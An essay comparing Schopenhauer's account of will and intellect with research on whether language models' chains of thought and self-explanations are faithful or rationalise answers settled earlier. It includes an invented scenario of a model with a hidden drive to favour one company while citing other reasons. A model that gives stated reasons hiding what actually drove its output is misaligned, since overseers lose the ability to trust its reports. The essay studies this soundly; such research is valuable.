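# Schopenhauer's will and intellect, and whether a language model's stated reasoning rationalises a prior drive

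## What a language model's stated reasoning is, and three ways it can come too late

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and readily give reasons for their answers. If someone asks which kettle to buy, the assistant will name one and explain the choice. But the explanation may have little to do with how the model came to name that kettle. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether the steps its model writes down are the ones the model took, or are sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

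People have long had the same worry about each other. In *On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness* (2018 in the Cambridge translation), the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) held that the core of a person is the will, a striving that has no knowledge of its own, and that the intellect is secondary, a function of the brain that serves the will. He thought the intellect has no access to the will's decisions, so people often sincerely give a motive other than the one they acted on.

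Critics suspect language models of something similar, but they may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces text.

### How a model writes

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on a text that is now one token longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the procedure in one line:

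S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Here S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". This loop produces both the reasoning and the answer.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they have time to read the board and add one word. The person could still solve hard problems by leaving notes. But the notes would not have to record every calculation, and they could be in a private code, so a visitor who read them as plain English might badly misunderstand them.

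Their second illustration is a program that computes each Catalan number from the ones before it. (The Catalan numbers, which turn up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42.) The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42, but that list doesn't explain how it calculated 42. The program would also work just as well if it added ten to each number when writing it down and subtracted ten when reading it back. Text can help produce an answer without accurately describing how the answer was produced.

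Between reading and writing come the activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers a model computes between the words it takes in and the words it puts out. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design built from a stack of layers. Each token position has one running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, write the update, slightly simplified here, as

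h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Layer ℓ adds two contributions to the stream. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP transforms the information already at each position. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers added.

A language model can already have an answer while it writes three paragraphs of deliberation, even if only the text survives from one step to the next. The question stays in the text, so if the model's layers work out an answer on reading it, that result is available at every later step, because the model would compute exactly the same activations over the question each time. (In practice the software stores these activations to avoid recomputing them, but the store holds nothing that couldn't be regenerated from the text.)

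### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

From here on, "stated reasoning" means any text in which a model gives reasons for an output. Stated reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how researchers found in 2022 that models do better on simple logic and maths problems when asked to think step by step, and how developers have trained "reasoning models" to do so unasked since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A chain of thought may help cause the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from that text.

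A self-explanation comes after the answer, when someone asks the model why it answered as it did, so it cannot have caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that the explanation comes from a separate computation, a further run of the model over a text that already contains the answer, and that this run is not guaranteed to use what drove the decision. The model may build a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading more transcripts will not settle whether it did, because when an explanation omits a known influence, the run that produced it may not have used that influence or may have used it without naming it, and the text looks the same either way.

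Users of commercial products often don't see either kind in its original form. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic withhold the full chains of thought of their reasoning models, and users may see a tidied summary instead.

Stated reasoning is faithful when it matches what produced the output. Reasoning can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful, so the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility. Rationalisation is stated reasoning that presents something other than the output's cause as the grounds for it, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term "post hoc reasoning" for cases in which the answer is determined before the chain of thought begins.

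These definitions are easy to confuse. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for unfaithful chains of thought, defines post hoc reasoning as steps "retroactively constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer". This combines a claim about when the model reached its answer with a claim about whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The two claims are separate, because a model can reach an answer early and still state its real reasons for it.

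### Two kettles

Suppose someone asks a model to recommend one of two kettles, the Alder or the Birch. The model writes a paragraph of comparison and recommends the Birch. (The example is invented.)

If the kettles are identical except that the Birch costs half as much, the model's activations may decisively favour the Birch as soon as it has read the question. The model then writes a paragraph citing the price. Its reasons come after the answer was settled, but they are still correct because the price did decide it. This is post hoc reasoning without rationalisation, and people do it whenever they explain an obvious choice. At most, one could object that the paragraph reads like live deliberation when none took place.

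In another case, the Birch and Alder kettles are closely matched. The model compares their capacity, noise and guarantee, and its recommendation depends on how that written reasoning goes, so nothing was settled in advance. But the user happened to list the Birch first, which tilted the comparison in its favour. With the order reversed, the model would recommend the Alder. The written reasoning never mentions the order, so it omits a cause of the answer. That cause is a quirk, favouring the first item on a list. It is a disposition, meaning a standing tendency to produce one kind of output in one kind of situation, and hardly anyone would call it an aim.

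Early settlement and omission can also occur together. Suppose the question includes a sentence reporting that an expert prefers the Birch. That sentence fixes the answer at once, and the model then writes a paragraph about noise without mentioning the expert. This is rationalisation of a settled answer, and probably the case most people have in mind. Even so, the model has no attachment to the Birch, since it stops leaning that way when the sentence is deleted.

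A drive requires much more. In the sense used here, it is a lasting disposition towards an outcome that shows itself across many different situations, and the word doesn't imply feeling. If the Birch's maker also sold toasters, insurance and software, a model with a drive to favour the company might recommend its toasters, soften criticism of it when summarising the news, and use its software when writing code even where a rival's would do. These outputs all tend to bring the company more business. If the same drive led the model to recommend the Birch, but its paragraph about kettles mentions only noise and guarantees, the comparison with Schopenhauer starts to look serious. If the model writes openly that it favours the company, it has a drive but is not rationalising.

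The title question combines three claims: the answer was settled before the reasons were written, the reasons leave out something that caused the answer, and the omitted cause is a lasting drive. Researchers test the first claim by changing the reasoning text or by looking inside the model before it has written any. They can test the second by changing the suspected cause, such as the order of the list, while holding the rest of the question fixed. No conversation about kettles could establish the third, because a drive shows only across situations.

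### What probes and steering can show

The usual tool for looking inside is a probe, a simple predictor that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues build theirs for questions with two possible answers, yes and no. They record the activations at the last token before the chain of thought starts, average them over the runs that ended in "yes", average them over the runs that ended in "no", and subtract:

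w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result w is a direction in activation space. The more closely the activations for a new question point along w, the more confidently the probe predicts "yes". The probe's score is its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if every "yes" run ranks above every "no" run.

A high score shows that information about the coming answer is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target. In the kettle case, a probe might predict "Birch" from the price difference, as any onlooker could, even though the model still needed its paragraph to get from the prices to a recommendation. A standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. This exposes a probe so flexible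 that it would find a pattern in anything, but does not show whether the model uses what the probe found.

Steering goes further because it interferes. Researchers add a direction v to the activations while the model runs, with a strength α that they choose,

h̃ = h + αv

and watch the output. If a push along the "Alder" direction makes the model recommend the Alder, that direction can affect the answer. A big enough push in any direction may scramble the model, though, and a model reduced to guessing between two options will change its answer about half the time. Cox and colleagues therefore compare their push with one of equal length at right angles to it.

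Barez and colleagues warn that even successful steering can disturb several things at once, or produce the behaviour by an unintended route. They treat it as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. Eftekharizadeh summarises the difficulty as a chain of inequalities: present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used. A model can contain information, researchers can trace an effect to a few components, and interfering with those components can change the output, even if the model didn't use that information to produce what it wrote.

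### Should anyone call it reasoning?

Some researchers would reject the question at the outset. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the text a model writes before its answer should not be called reasoning or thinking. Training typically rewards the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the steps. When a model writes "aha", its next run differs from the last only in having one more token to read, so the word does not report a sudden realisation. In the group's own maze experiments, models trained on solution steps from the wrong mazes did at least as well as models trained on the right ones. The group also thinks the label does harm, because readers who see the intermediate text become more willing to accept wrong answers.

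Subbarao Kambhampati suggested to Quanta Magazine that the text works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, and that the particular words hardly matter. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". The maze models are very different from the systems Bubeck has in mind.

Researchers can measure whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, even if Kambhampati's group is right that the text does not mean anything and so, it may seem, cannot rationalise anything. They can replace the paragraph in favour of the Birch with one in favour of the Alder and see which kettle the model recommends. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines faithfulness using this kind of swap. It alters a reasoning step so that it no longer fits the question, then checks whether the answer follows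 the step or the question. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark, uses a similar test to separate reasons that determine an answer from justifications added to it. Both standards require more than a match between the stated reasons and the causes of the answer. The paragraph about the half-price Birch could fail them even if every word in it were true, so a published rate of "unfaithful" reasoning is not necessarily a rate of false reasons.

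Kambhampati and colleagues allow for such work. They object to users taking the text to show what happens inside the model, but they expressly exempt research into how the text helps the model itself. They also set aside explanations given after the fact, so their argument doesn't cover self-explanations. Their objection does rule out treating "I chose the Birch because it is quieter" as testimony merely because it reads like testimony.

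The results of the swap also need careful interpretation. Deleting the reasoning tests whether the model needed it, while substituting contrary reasoning tests whether the substitute can change the model's answer. Cox and colleagues insist that these are separate questions. A model may be able to pick the Birch without writing any reasoning and still switch to the Alder when an argument for the Alder is inserted into its own text.

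## What Schopenhauer held about the will and the intellect

Schopenhauer held a version of all three claims, about the early decision, the omitted motive and the lasting drive, as they apply to human beings. He argues for them most fully in chapter 19 of the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation*, which he added in 1844 to the original book of 1818. The chapter mixes broad claims about the nature of reality with everyday observations about contracts, bookkeeping and asking for advice. Most of these observations do not depend on the metaphysics, and they are the part relevant to stated reasoning.

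### Will, intellect and motive

Schopenhauer uses the word "will" far more widely than ordinary English does, where it means a power of deciding. He counts wishing, hoping, fearing, loving and hating as movements of the will, and a decision is only such a movement on its way to becoming an action. Günter Zöller, in Janaway's *The Cambridge Companion to Schopenhauer* (1999), explains that this broke with Immanuel Kant, on whose work Schopenhauer built and who had treated the will as reason applied to action. For Schopenhauer, the will is separate from reason and blind, without even a picture of what it is striving for.

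In Schopenhauer, an "act of will" is a willed action, as Janaway points out in *Necessity, responsibility and character* (2012). Willing to raise an arm is not a private mental event that then causes the arm to move. The willing and the movement are one event, which the person feels from inside and everyone else sees from outside.

Schopenhauer bases his metaphysics on this double view of the body. Kant had distinguished things as they appear to us, in space and time and linked by cause and effect, from things as they are in themselves, which he thought nobody could know. Schopenhauer replies that everyone knows their own willing from the inside, and he infers that the rest of nature, even falling water, is the same striving without consciousness. A reader can reject this inference and still accept most of what he says about people.

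The intellect is the capacity to perceive, form concepts and reason. Animals can perceive too, but people can also think about what is absent, past or merely possible. *‘Fine, Invisible Threads’* (Murphy, 2022) takes its title from Schopenhauer's image of this difference, in which coarse, visible ropes pull an animal about, while thoughts steer a person like fine threads that an onlooker cannot see.

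Schopenhauer uses "motive" to mean an object or thought that the intellect presents and to which the will responds, rather than a desire. In Murphy's example, an owl dives at a vole, and its motive is the vole it sees. A motive's effect depends on character, the particular bent of a person's will. One person who notices a dropped wallet may pocket it, while another looks for the owner. Schopenhauer thinks that a given motive acting on a given character produces an action as strictly as any cause produces its effect. In Zöller's reading, the motive draws the action out of the character rather than creating it.

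### Why the intellect comes second

Schopenhauer believed that every philosopher before him had treated thinking as the core of a person and willing as its product. He gives a dozen numbered arguments for reversing this order, and their quality varies widely.

Several of Schopenhauer's arguments compare living things. A polyp, an insect and a human being differ vastly in what they can know, but all of them want things, and the insect wants as completely as the human does. A newborn child screams and struggles before it knows of anything to want. Schopenhauer concludes that wanting is the constant element, and that intelligence is an organ, like hoofs or claws, that each species has to the degree it needs. Other arguments concern how the two behave in a grown person. Thinking is tiring, and the brain has to sleep, but nobody needs a rest from wanting. Fear, anger and joy disrupt a person's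 thinking, but thinking hardly ever disrupts wanting as directly. Some people combine a ferocious will with very little understanding, which would be odd if the understanding produced the will.

He also appeals to how people assign blame. A person who has done something bad would much rather plead stupidity than malice, and their friends will excuse a dirty trick as an error of judgment. Everyone seems to regard a fault in the intellect as a defect in a person's equipment, and only a fault in the will as a fault in the person.

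The animal comparison shows that wanting can exist with very little intelligence, but not that it still governs a highly intelligent creature. The argument from tiredness works only if the heartbeat and the healing of wounds during sleep count as willing, and only someone who already accepts Schopenhauer's metaphysics would count them. The argument from blame relies on customs that may rest on a mistake. Some of the supporting physiology is also outdated, such as the claim, which Schopenhauer takes from Bichat, that great mental activity requires a short neck. His cases of self-deception are much better evidence because readers can check what they describe.

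### Finding out what one wanted

Schopenhauer held that the intellect presents a motive to the will and learns only afterwards how the will responds. He compares the intellect to a chemist who adds a reagent and waits to see what happens.

Schopenhauer held that a person can want something without knowing it and discover the wish only through his reaction to events. A man who has a plan but also a scruple about it may believe himself undecided while he doesn't yet know whether the plan is feasible. When he hears that it can go ahead, he is astonished by a rush of joy, which shows that he had been firmly attached to the plan all along. Another man has eagerly signed a contract. As its burdens grow, he begins to suspect that he regrets it, but he assures himself that he would do the same again even if nothing bound him. When the other party unexpectedly breaks the contract, he is surprised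 to feel relieved. An heir may learn in the same way, and with some shame, that he had wished a relative dead.

In each of these cases, Schopenhauer infers an earlier want from a later feeling, but the feeling could be new. A plan may simply become more attractive once it is possible. The contract is the most convincing case because the man had a definite belief that he would sign again if he were free, and the breach tested it.

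In a fourth, stronger case, someone refrains from an act and believes his reason is moral. When the act later stops being dangerous, he does it. The moral objection is as good as it was before, so it cannot have been enough to hold him back. Like reversing the order of the two kettles, this is a counterfactual test. The suspected cause is removed, the professed reason stays, and the behaviour changes.

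Schopenhauer concludes that fear alone had restrained the man, but the case cannot show this. Perhaps it took both fear and his moral objection to restrain him, and he would have braved the danger if he had seen nothing wrong in the act. Testing this would require removing the moral objection while leaving the danger in place. Schopenhauer also assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime, such as the strength of the man's scruples.

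Schopenhauer thought that people miss their own motives out of vanity. The true motive would damage their good opinion of themselves, and they may sincerely think themselves incapable of acting on it. This explains why people overlook discreditable motives, but not why they would overlook a harmless one, such as a liking for whatever comes first on a list.

A different argument, from his essay on the freedom of the will (1841), covers both. A man stands in the street at six in the evening. He tells himself that he could go to the club, climb the tower to see the sunset, or walk out of the city gate and never come back, but that he is going home to his wife of his own free will. Schopenhauer compares him to water that says it could rise in waves or boil away, but is lying still in a pond by choice. Water can do all of those things, but only when something causes it to. As Janaway reconstructs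 the argument, the man can learn from introspection that he can do what he wills, but not what made him will it. On this view, people can miss a motive even when they have nothing to hide, because introspection does not show the link between a motive and the willing it causes.

Schopenhauer extends the point to intentions. He calls the intellect the will's confidant, but "a confidant that is not told everything". In his view, a bold resolution is only a promise, and people tend to have a slight doubt about whether they mean it until they have carried it out.

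### Errors that lean one way

Inclination can also affect the reasoning itself. When people do their accounts, Schopenhauer says, they make mistakes much more often in their own favour than against it, without the slightest dishonest intention. No single slip could show this. A careless but unbiased bookkeeper would err in each direction about equally often, so the evidence lies in the tally. Suppose a shopkeeper makes 20 errors and 15 of them favour the shop (the figures are invented). If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 15 or more in the shop's favour would be

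P(X ≥ 15) = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. The removed danger was a test on one decision. This is a statistical test, and it can reveal a bias in someone who would sincerely deny having one and whom no single entry would convict.

Schopenhauer gives no figures of his own. He also overlooks the possibility that shopkeepers check a total more carefully when it comes out against them. They would then make errors in both directions equally often, but catch more of the ones that hurt them. Self-interest would still bias the books, but through the checking rather than the original errors.

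His other examples are harder to count. A person lists every way an important matter could turn out, feels sure the list is complete, and then meets an outcome that was not on it, nearly always a worse one. Schopenhauer pictures the will covering the worst case with its hand. (Melancholy people have the opposite bias and can see only the worst.) Someone with a hypothesis readily notices whatever confirms it and misses the rest. Scholars fail to see the merit of a discovery that contradicts what they teach, until one of them plagiarises it and picks out the best parts without difficulty. Like the removed danger, the theft separates two explanations that had looked the same from outside, by showing that the scholars could see the merit but did not want to.

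In his remark about advice, Schopenhauer also claims that when an adviser has a stake in the matter, their will dictates the answer before the question reaches their judgment. His evidence does not establish this timing. He has noticed that advisers with a stake tend to give advice that suits them, but an adviser who considered the question at length, leaning towards self-interest at every step, would give the same advice. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to know what the adviser was already going to say before they began considering the question.

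Schopenhauer holds that the will can keep a thought out of a person's mind even though it has no knowledge of its own. It learns from the intellect that a train of thought would bring on shame or anger, and then forbids the intellect to pursue it. The intellect must therefore already have followed the thought far enough to recognise it as painful. Gardner, in *Schopenhauer, Will, and the Unconscious* (1999), finds this as close as it could be to Freud's account of repression.

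In Schopenhauer's theory of madness, the intellect completely loses certain events that the will cannot bear to see, and arbitrary inventions fill the gaps. Philosophy Now's *Psychoanalysis and Philosophy II* quotes the passage. Gardner explains that Schopenhauer regards this as an intensified form of a normal process. The will also resists unwelcome facts in healthy people, but they eventually absorb these facts and their memories stay coherent. So inventing a whole past belongs to his account of madness, while the sane people in chapter 19 mostly misjudge which of several real considerations moved them.

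### What the intellect does for the will

Schopenhauer does not claim that people always decide first and think up reasons afterwards, and in much of chapter 19 he says the opposite.

Schopenhauer asks the reader to imagine sitting alone and thinking over their affairs. Their heart tightens when they picture a danger that really threatens them, and lightens when they picture things turning out well. Remembering an old insult makes them angry, then the memory of a lost love replaces the anger with longing. Thoughts alone have produced these emotions, which Schopenhauer sums up by saying that "the intellect plays, and the will must dance to it". His favourite image for the partnership is a strong blind man carrying a lame man who can see. The blind man is the will, and he needs the lame man, the intellect, to guide him.

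In Schopenhauer's account, reasoning sometimes comes before the decision. The intellect works through a mass of facts to find which of two courses better serves the will's interests. The will rests in the meantime, then comes in like a sultan entering his council, to approve or reject. In other cases the will cannot wait for the intellect. The first scraps of news provoke anger or hope, and the person acts before understanding the situation, usually regretting it later. Schopenhauer calls this fault precipitation and thinks nearly everyone has it to some degree.

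The will's priority therefore means two different things in Schopenhauer. A person's character always comes before their reasoning, in the sense that what they would welcome or refuse does not depend on an argument. A particular decision may come before the reasoning or result from it. Someone who badly wants to be rich may not know which of two investments to choose until they have done the sums. The sums then settle the choice, but they did not create the wish to be rich. Evidence that the choice depended on the sums would refute the claim that this decision came before the reasoning, but not the claim about character.

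Schopenhauer also thinks that need sharpens the mind. A dull man becomes acute where his own wishes are concerned, and old foxes owe their cunning to a lifetime of hunger and danger. So a strong interest may improve a person's thinking about how to get something while spoiling their judgment of whether they have a right to it. The quality of someone's reasoning therefore doesn't reliably show whether they have a hidden motive.

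### A character that knowledge cannot change

Schopenhauer holds that reasoning can change how people act but not what they fundamentally want. They may learn of a better means to what they want, or discover that they have misjudged their situation, and act differently as a result. He says that thinking knowledge could change their fundamental wants is like believing that the lantern a man carries at night makes him walk.

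As evidence, he describes a man who recognises a serious fault in his character, sincerely resolves to give it up, and commits it again at the next opportunity. After this has happened several times, the man concludes that the fault is part of him. He goes on condemning what he does, but his understanding has no effect on it. Schopenhauer also thinks that character shows itself in childhood and lasts into old age, after the intellect has failed. He observes that people laugh about the silly things they did as children but keep quiet about the malicious ones, because they feel that malice still counts against them. As Zöller summarises the view, character is innate and constant, and people discover it, in themselves as in others, only over time.

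This is the hardest part of the theory to test. Schopenhauer can take the repentant man's relapse as a sign that his character has not changed, and lasting reform as a sign that he has learned a better way to get what he always wanted. No behaviour could count against the claim unless somebody specifies the underlying want beforehand. The relapses alone are weak evidence, since a strong habit would produce them just as well.

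Schopenhauer allows two exceptions to his view that the intellect serves the will, and one is genius. A few people have more intellect than the will needs. For a time their intellect works independently of the will, and they see things without asking what use they are. Schopenhauer thinks great art comes from such moments. He also thinks that so much intellect reduces a person's energy for action, and that history's men of action have therefore seldom been geniuses.

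The other exception is what Schopenhauer calls denial of the will, a state in which a person stops striving altogether and is indifferent to their own fortunes. Janaway, in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism* (1999), describes two ways into it. Extreme suffering may break a person's attachment to life. More rarely, a saint comes to see that individuals are not really separate, takes on everyone's suffering, and no longer has any wish to affirm such a world. Nobody can reach this state by deciding to, because deciding is itself an act of will.

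### Objections

Readers have long noticed a circle in Schopenhauer's system. He agrees with Kant that the intellect supplies the forms of space, time and causality, so a world of objects exists only for an intellect. But he also gives a natural history in which the will produces stones, plants, animals and finally brains, and the intellect is what a brain does. The brain must therefore develop in a world that already depends on an intellect. Ernst Cassirer concluded that will and intellect ought to have equal status, and *The Paradox*, a chapter of *Schopenhauer's Broken World-View*, endorses his conclusion.

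Zöller thinks we can break the circle by taking "intellect" and "body" in two senses each. The intellect belongs to reality as it is in itself when considered as a manifestation of the will, and to the world of appearances when considered as a brain that an anatomist could examine. Likewise, the body that gives rise to the intellect is the will itself, while the body that depends on the intellect is the one we perceive. This removes the contradiction, though Zöller grants that Schopenhauer never explains how the two intellects can be one and the same. Schopenhauer's psychology doesn't depend on the answer. Someone who believes that brains evolved in a world that already existed can avoid the circle by dropping the Kantian premise, and can still accept psychological claims such as that bookkeepers err in their own favour.

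Denial of the will raises a different difficulty, because if the intellect is only the will's tool, it is unclear how anything it learns could silence the will. Zöller replies that the will turns against itself, and that the saint's insight is only the occasion for this. *The Paradox* takes a name for the puzzle from a letter of 1852, in which Schopenhauer mocked his follower Frauenstädt for arguing, in effect, that the good God cannot commit suicide. Schopenhauer denied that his philosophy led to any such paradox. Even on Zöller's reading, though, the process begins with something the saint knows and ends all of the saint's willing, so knowledge has a deeper effect than the comparison with a lantern allows. One can answer that ending a will is different from redirecting it. That preserves the literal claim of chapter 19, but it means accepting at least one important exception to the intellect's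 role as the will's servant.

Murphy gives the intellect a larger role, arguing that for Schopenhauer recognition can itself move a person to act. Many commentators instead read Schopenhauer as a follower of David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone and that an action requires a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it. Murphy objects that Schopenhauer repeatedly calls cognition the medium of motives and says a motive works only if the person recognises it. For example, a rich man can act from compassion only if he knows what suffering is and what his money could do about it. Murphy imagines a teenager whose wealthy parents have taught her that the poor have only made bad choices. At university she comes to see a homeless veteran as someone who is suffering. On Murphy's reading, this recognition moves her to help, and a desire to help may follow from it.

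A defender of Hume will say that she always had a general wish to relieve suffering but had never had occasion to act on it. Murphy answers that nothing in her earlier behaviour supports this. But Schopenhauer held that character is innate, and Murphy allows that she was always the kind of person who would feel compassion once she saw things differently. So the dispute is partly about whether to call a tendency a desire before it has shown itself. The dispute still matters, because if Murphy is right, some actions have no earlier desire behind them for the stated reason to hide, and "I saw that he was suffering" could be the full and correct explanation.

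The emphasis on cognition makes the cases of self-deception hard to explain. D. W. Hamlyn argued that if a motive is something the intellect presents, then it exists as a motive only insofar as the person is aware of it, so unconscious motives are impossible. Murphy considers three responses. One is to accept that Schopenhauer contradicts himself. Another is to limit unconscious motives to actions that are not rational in his sense. The boldest is to keep unconscious desires but deny that they are motives. On this last view, the heir may have wanted the money for years without knowing it, but the conscious thought that her relative has died moves her to ask about the will.

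The man who thought he was refraining on moral grounds suggests a simpler answer. He was aware of the danger but did not realise that it was what stopped him. The case requires only that a person can be wrong about which of their conscious thoughts caused an action. Hamlyn adds a stronger condition, that the actor must see the motive as explaining the action, but chapter 19 describes many people who do not see their motives this way.

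Gardner argues that when Schopenhauer calls the will blind, he has in mind the bare striving in bodily action, and that purposes arise only in the will's manifestations. When someone raises an arm to signal to a friend, the purpose belongs to the signalling, while the striving in the arm contains no representation of the friend or of anything else. On this reading, even the phrase "will to life" does not name life as a goal, and the will that underlies all of nature is not a drive, because it is not directed at any outcome.

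An individual's character does have a direction, since one person is greedy and another kind. But Gardner also points out that character, for Schopenhauer, includes a person's conscious agency. Unlike Freud's theory, Schopenhauer's philosophy contains no separate part of the mind that is at once individual, unconscious and made of will. A Schopenhauerian will in a particular mind would therefore appear as a lasting tendency in what that mind does, not as a hidden second agent.

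### Five claims that can do without the metaphysics

Chapter 19 contains at least five claims that one can test without taking a position on things in themselves. Each could be true even if the others were false.

1. Priority of the decision: the choice is already settled when the weighing of reasons begins. Schopenhauer says this of advisers with a stake in the matter, and not of everybody. It is false of any decision that still depends on how the weighing goes.

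2. Distortion by inclination: errors lean towards what the reasoner wants. Showing this takes a tally of many errors, including those that the reasoner caught and corrected.

3. Concealment of the motive: people sincerely give one ground for an action when another moved them. The test is to remove the suspected motive and leave the professed one standing, and then, if possible, to do the reverse.

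4. Self-knowledge only by observation: people learn what they want from what they do and how they react. If so, what they say about their wants beforehand should be no more accurate than a forecast by someone else who has the same evidence. That evidence has to include feelings such as the sudden joy about the plan, which Schopenhauer thinks people do perceive directly.

5. One unchangeable drive: the same basic want runs through a person's conduct in very different situations, and teaching can redirect it but never alter it. A fair test has to state in advance what the want is, and what behaviour would show that it had changed.

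## What experiments on people show about stated reasons

Ernest Jones, a British follower of Sigmund Freud, introduced the word "rationalisation" to psychology in 1908, in a short paper he read to the first psychoanalytic congress in Salzburg. Freud later wrote, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), that the paper had supplied "an indispensable term". According to the entry *Ernest Jones* in No Subject, an online encyclopaedia of psychoanalysis, the term described how people make sense of their unconscious motivations. In this usage, every rationalisation has a hidden motive behind it, much as there is a hidden wish behind each of Schopenhauer's stories about the plan, the contract and the inheritance.

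Schopenhauer had only anecdotes as evidence. Psychologists have since run experiments in which they arranged the cause of a person's behaviour, so they knew what it was. People in these experiments often give false reasons for what they did, but in most cases there is no sign of a hidden desire.

### Causes that people fail to name

In the best-known experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance at the interviewer.

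In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall the pairs, but hardly anyone mentioned them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

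Nisbett and Wilson think that people find such reasons by consulting a general theory of what usually causes what. Their best evidence is a case in which people named a cause that had no effect. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it thought it had increased that impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so both groups seem to have been guessing from the same theory.

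People can also credit a real event that didn't help them instead of one that did. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord moving. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody, and they all credited the twirling.

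These results support Schopenhauer's view that people can be sincerely wrong about what moved them, but they give almost no support to his explanation, which was vanity. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately kept most of their situations free of anything that touched people's self-esteem, and people had little reason to be ashamed of preferring the right-hand stockings. They concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that "my mother uses Tide" may have been true and more important than the word pair. They also chose situations in which they expected people to go wrong, so their results don't show how often people make such errors in everyday life.

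### Explaining an action one did not choose

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. When the patient then looks straight ahead, each half receives only what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. In most people, only the left half can speak.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient, P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain received a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene. P.S. then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and a shovel with his left. Only the left half could speak, and it had not received the snowy scene. When asked why he had chosen those pictures, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

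Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account to fill a gap one hasn't noticed. In P.S., the gap existed because surgery had cut the route by which the information would have travelled. He had no discreditable reason for choosing a shovel, so the case shows that a person can confidently give false reasons without a motive. Such patients are rare and their brains are unusual, so the case doesn't show how often other people do this.

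Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got similar behaviour from ordinary volunteers with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. They detected no more than 26 per cent even when swaps reported in later interviews were counted, and in the remaining cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

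Independent raters found these defences as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons people gave for their real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. But one person praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped-in photograph, so part of that reason evidently came from the original choice.

Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas instead of faces, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple, people missed at least half of them.

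The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that detail and confidence don't help tell a real reason from an invented one. They raise the possibility that people invent all their reasons, but their experiment can't establish this, because someone who can invent a reason on demand may still report a real one when there is one.

Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, adds that when people construct reasons for choices they never made, they use the same brain network they use to understand other people. That fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, but brain regions serve many purposes, so the overlap alone proves little.

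### What a wish does to reasoning

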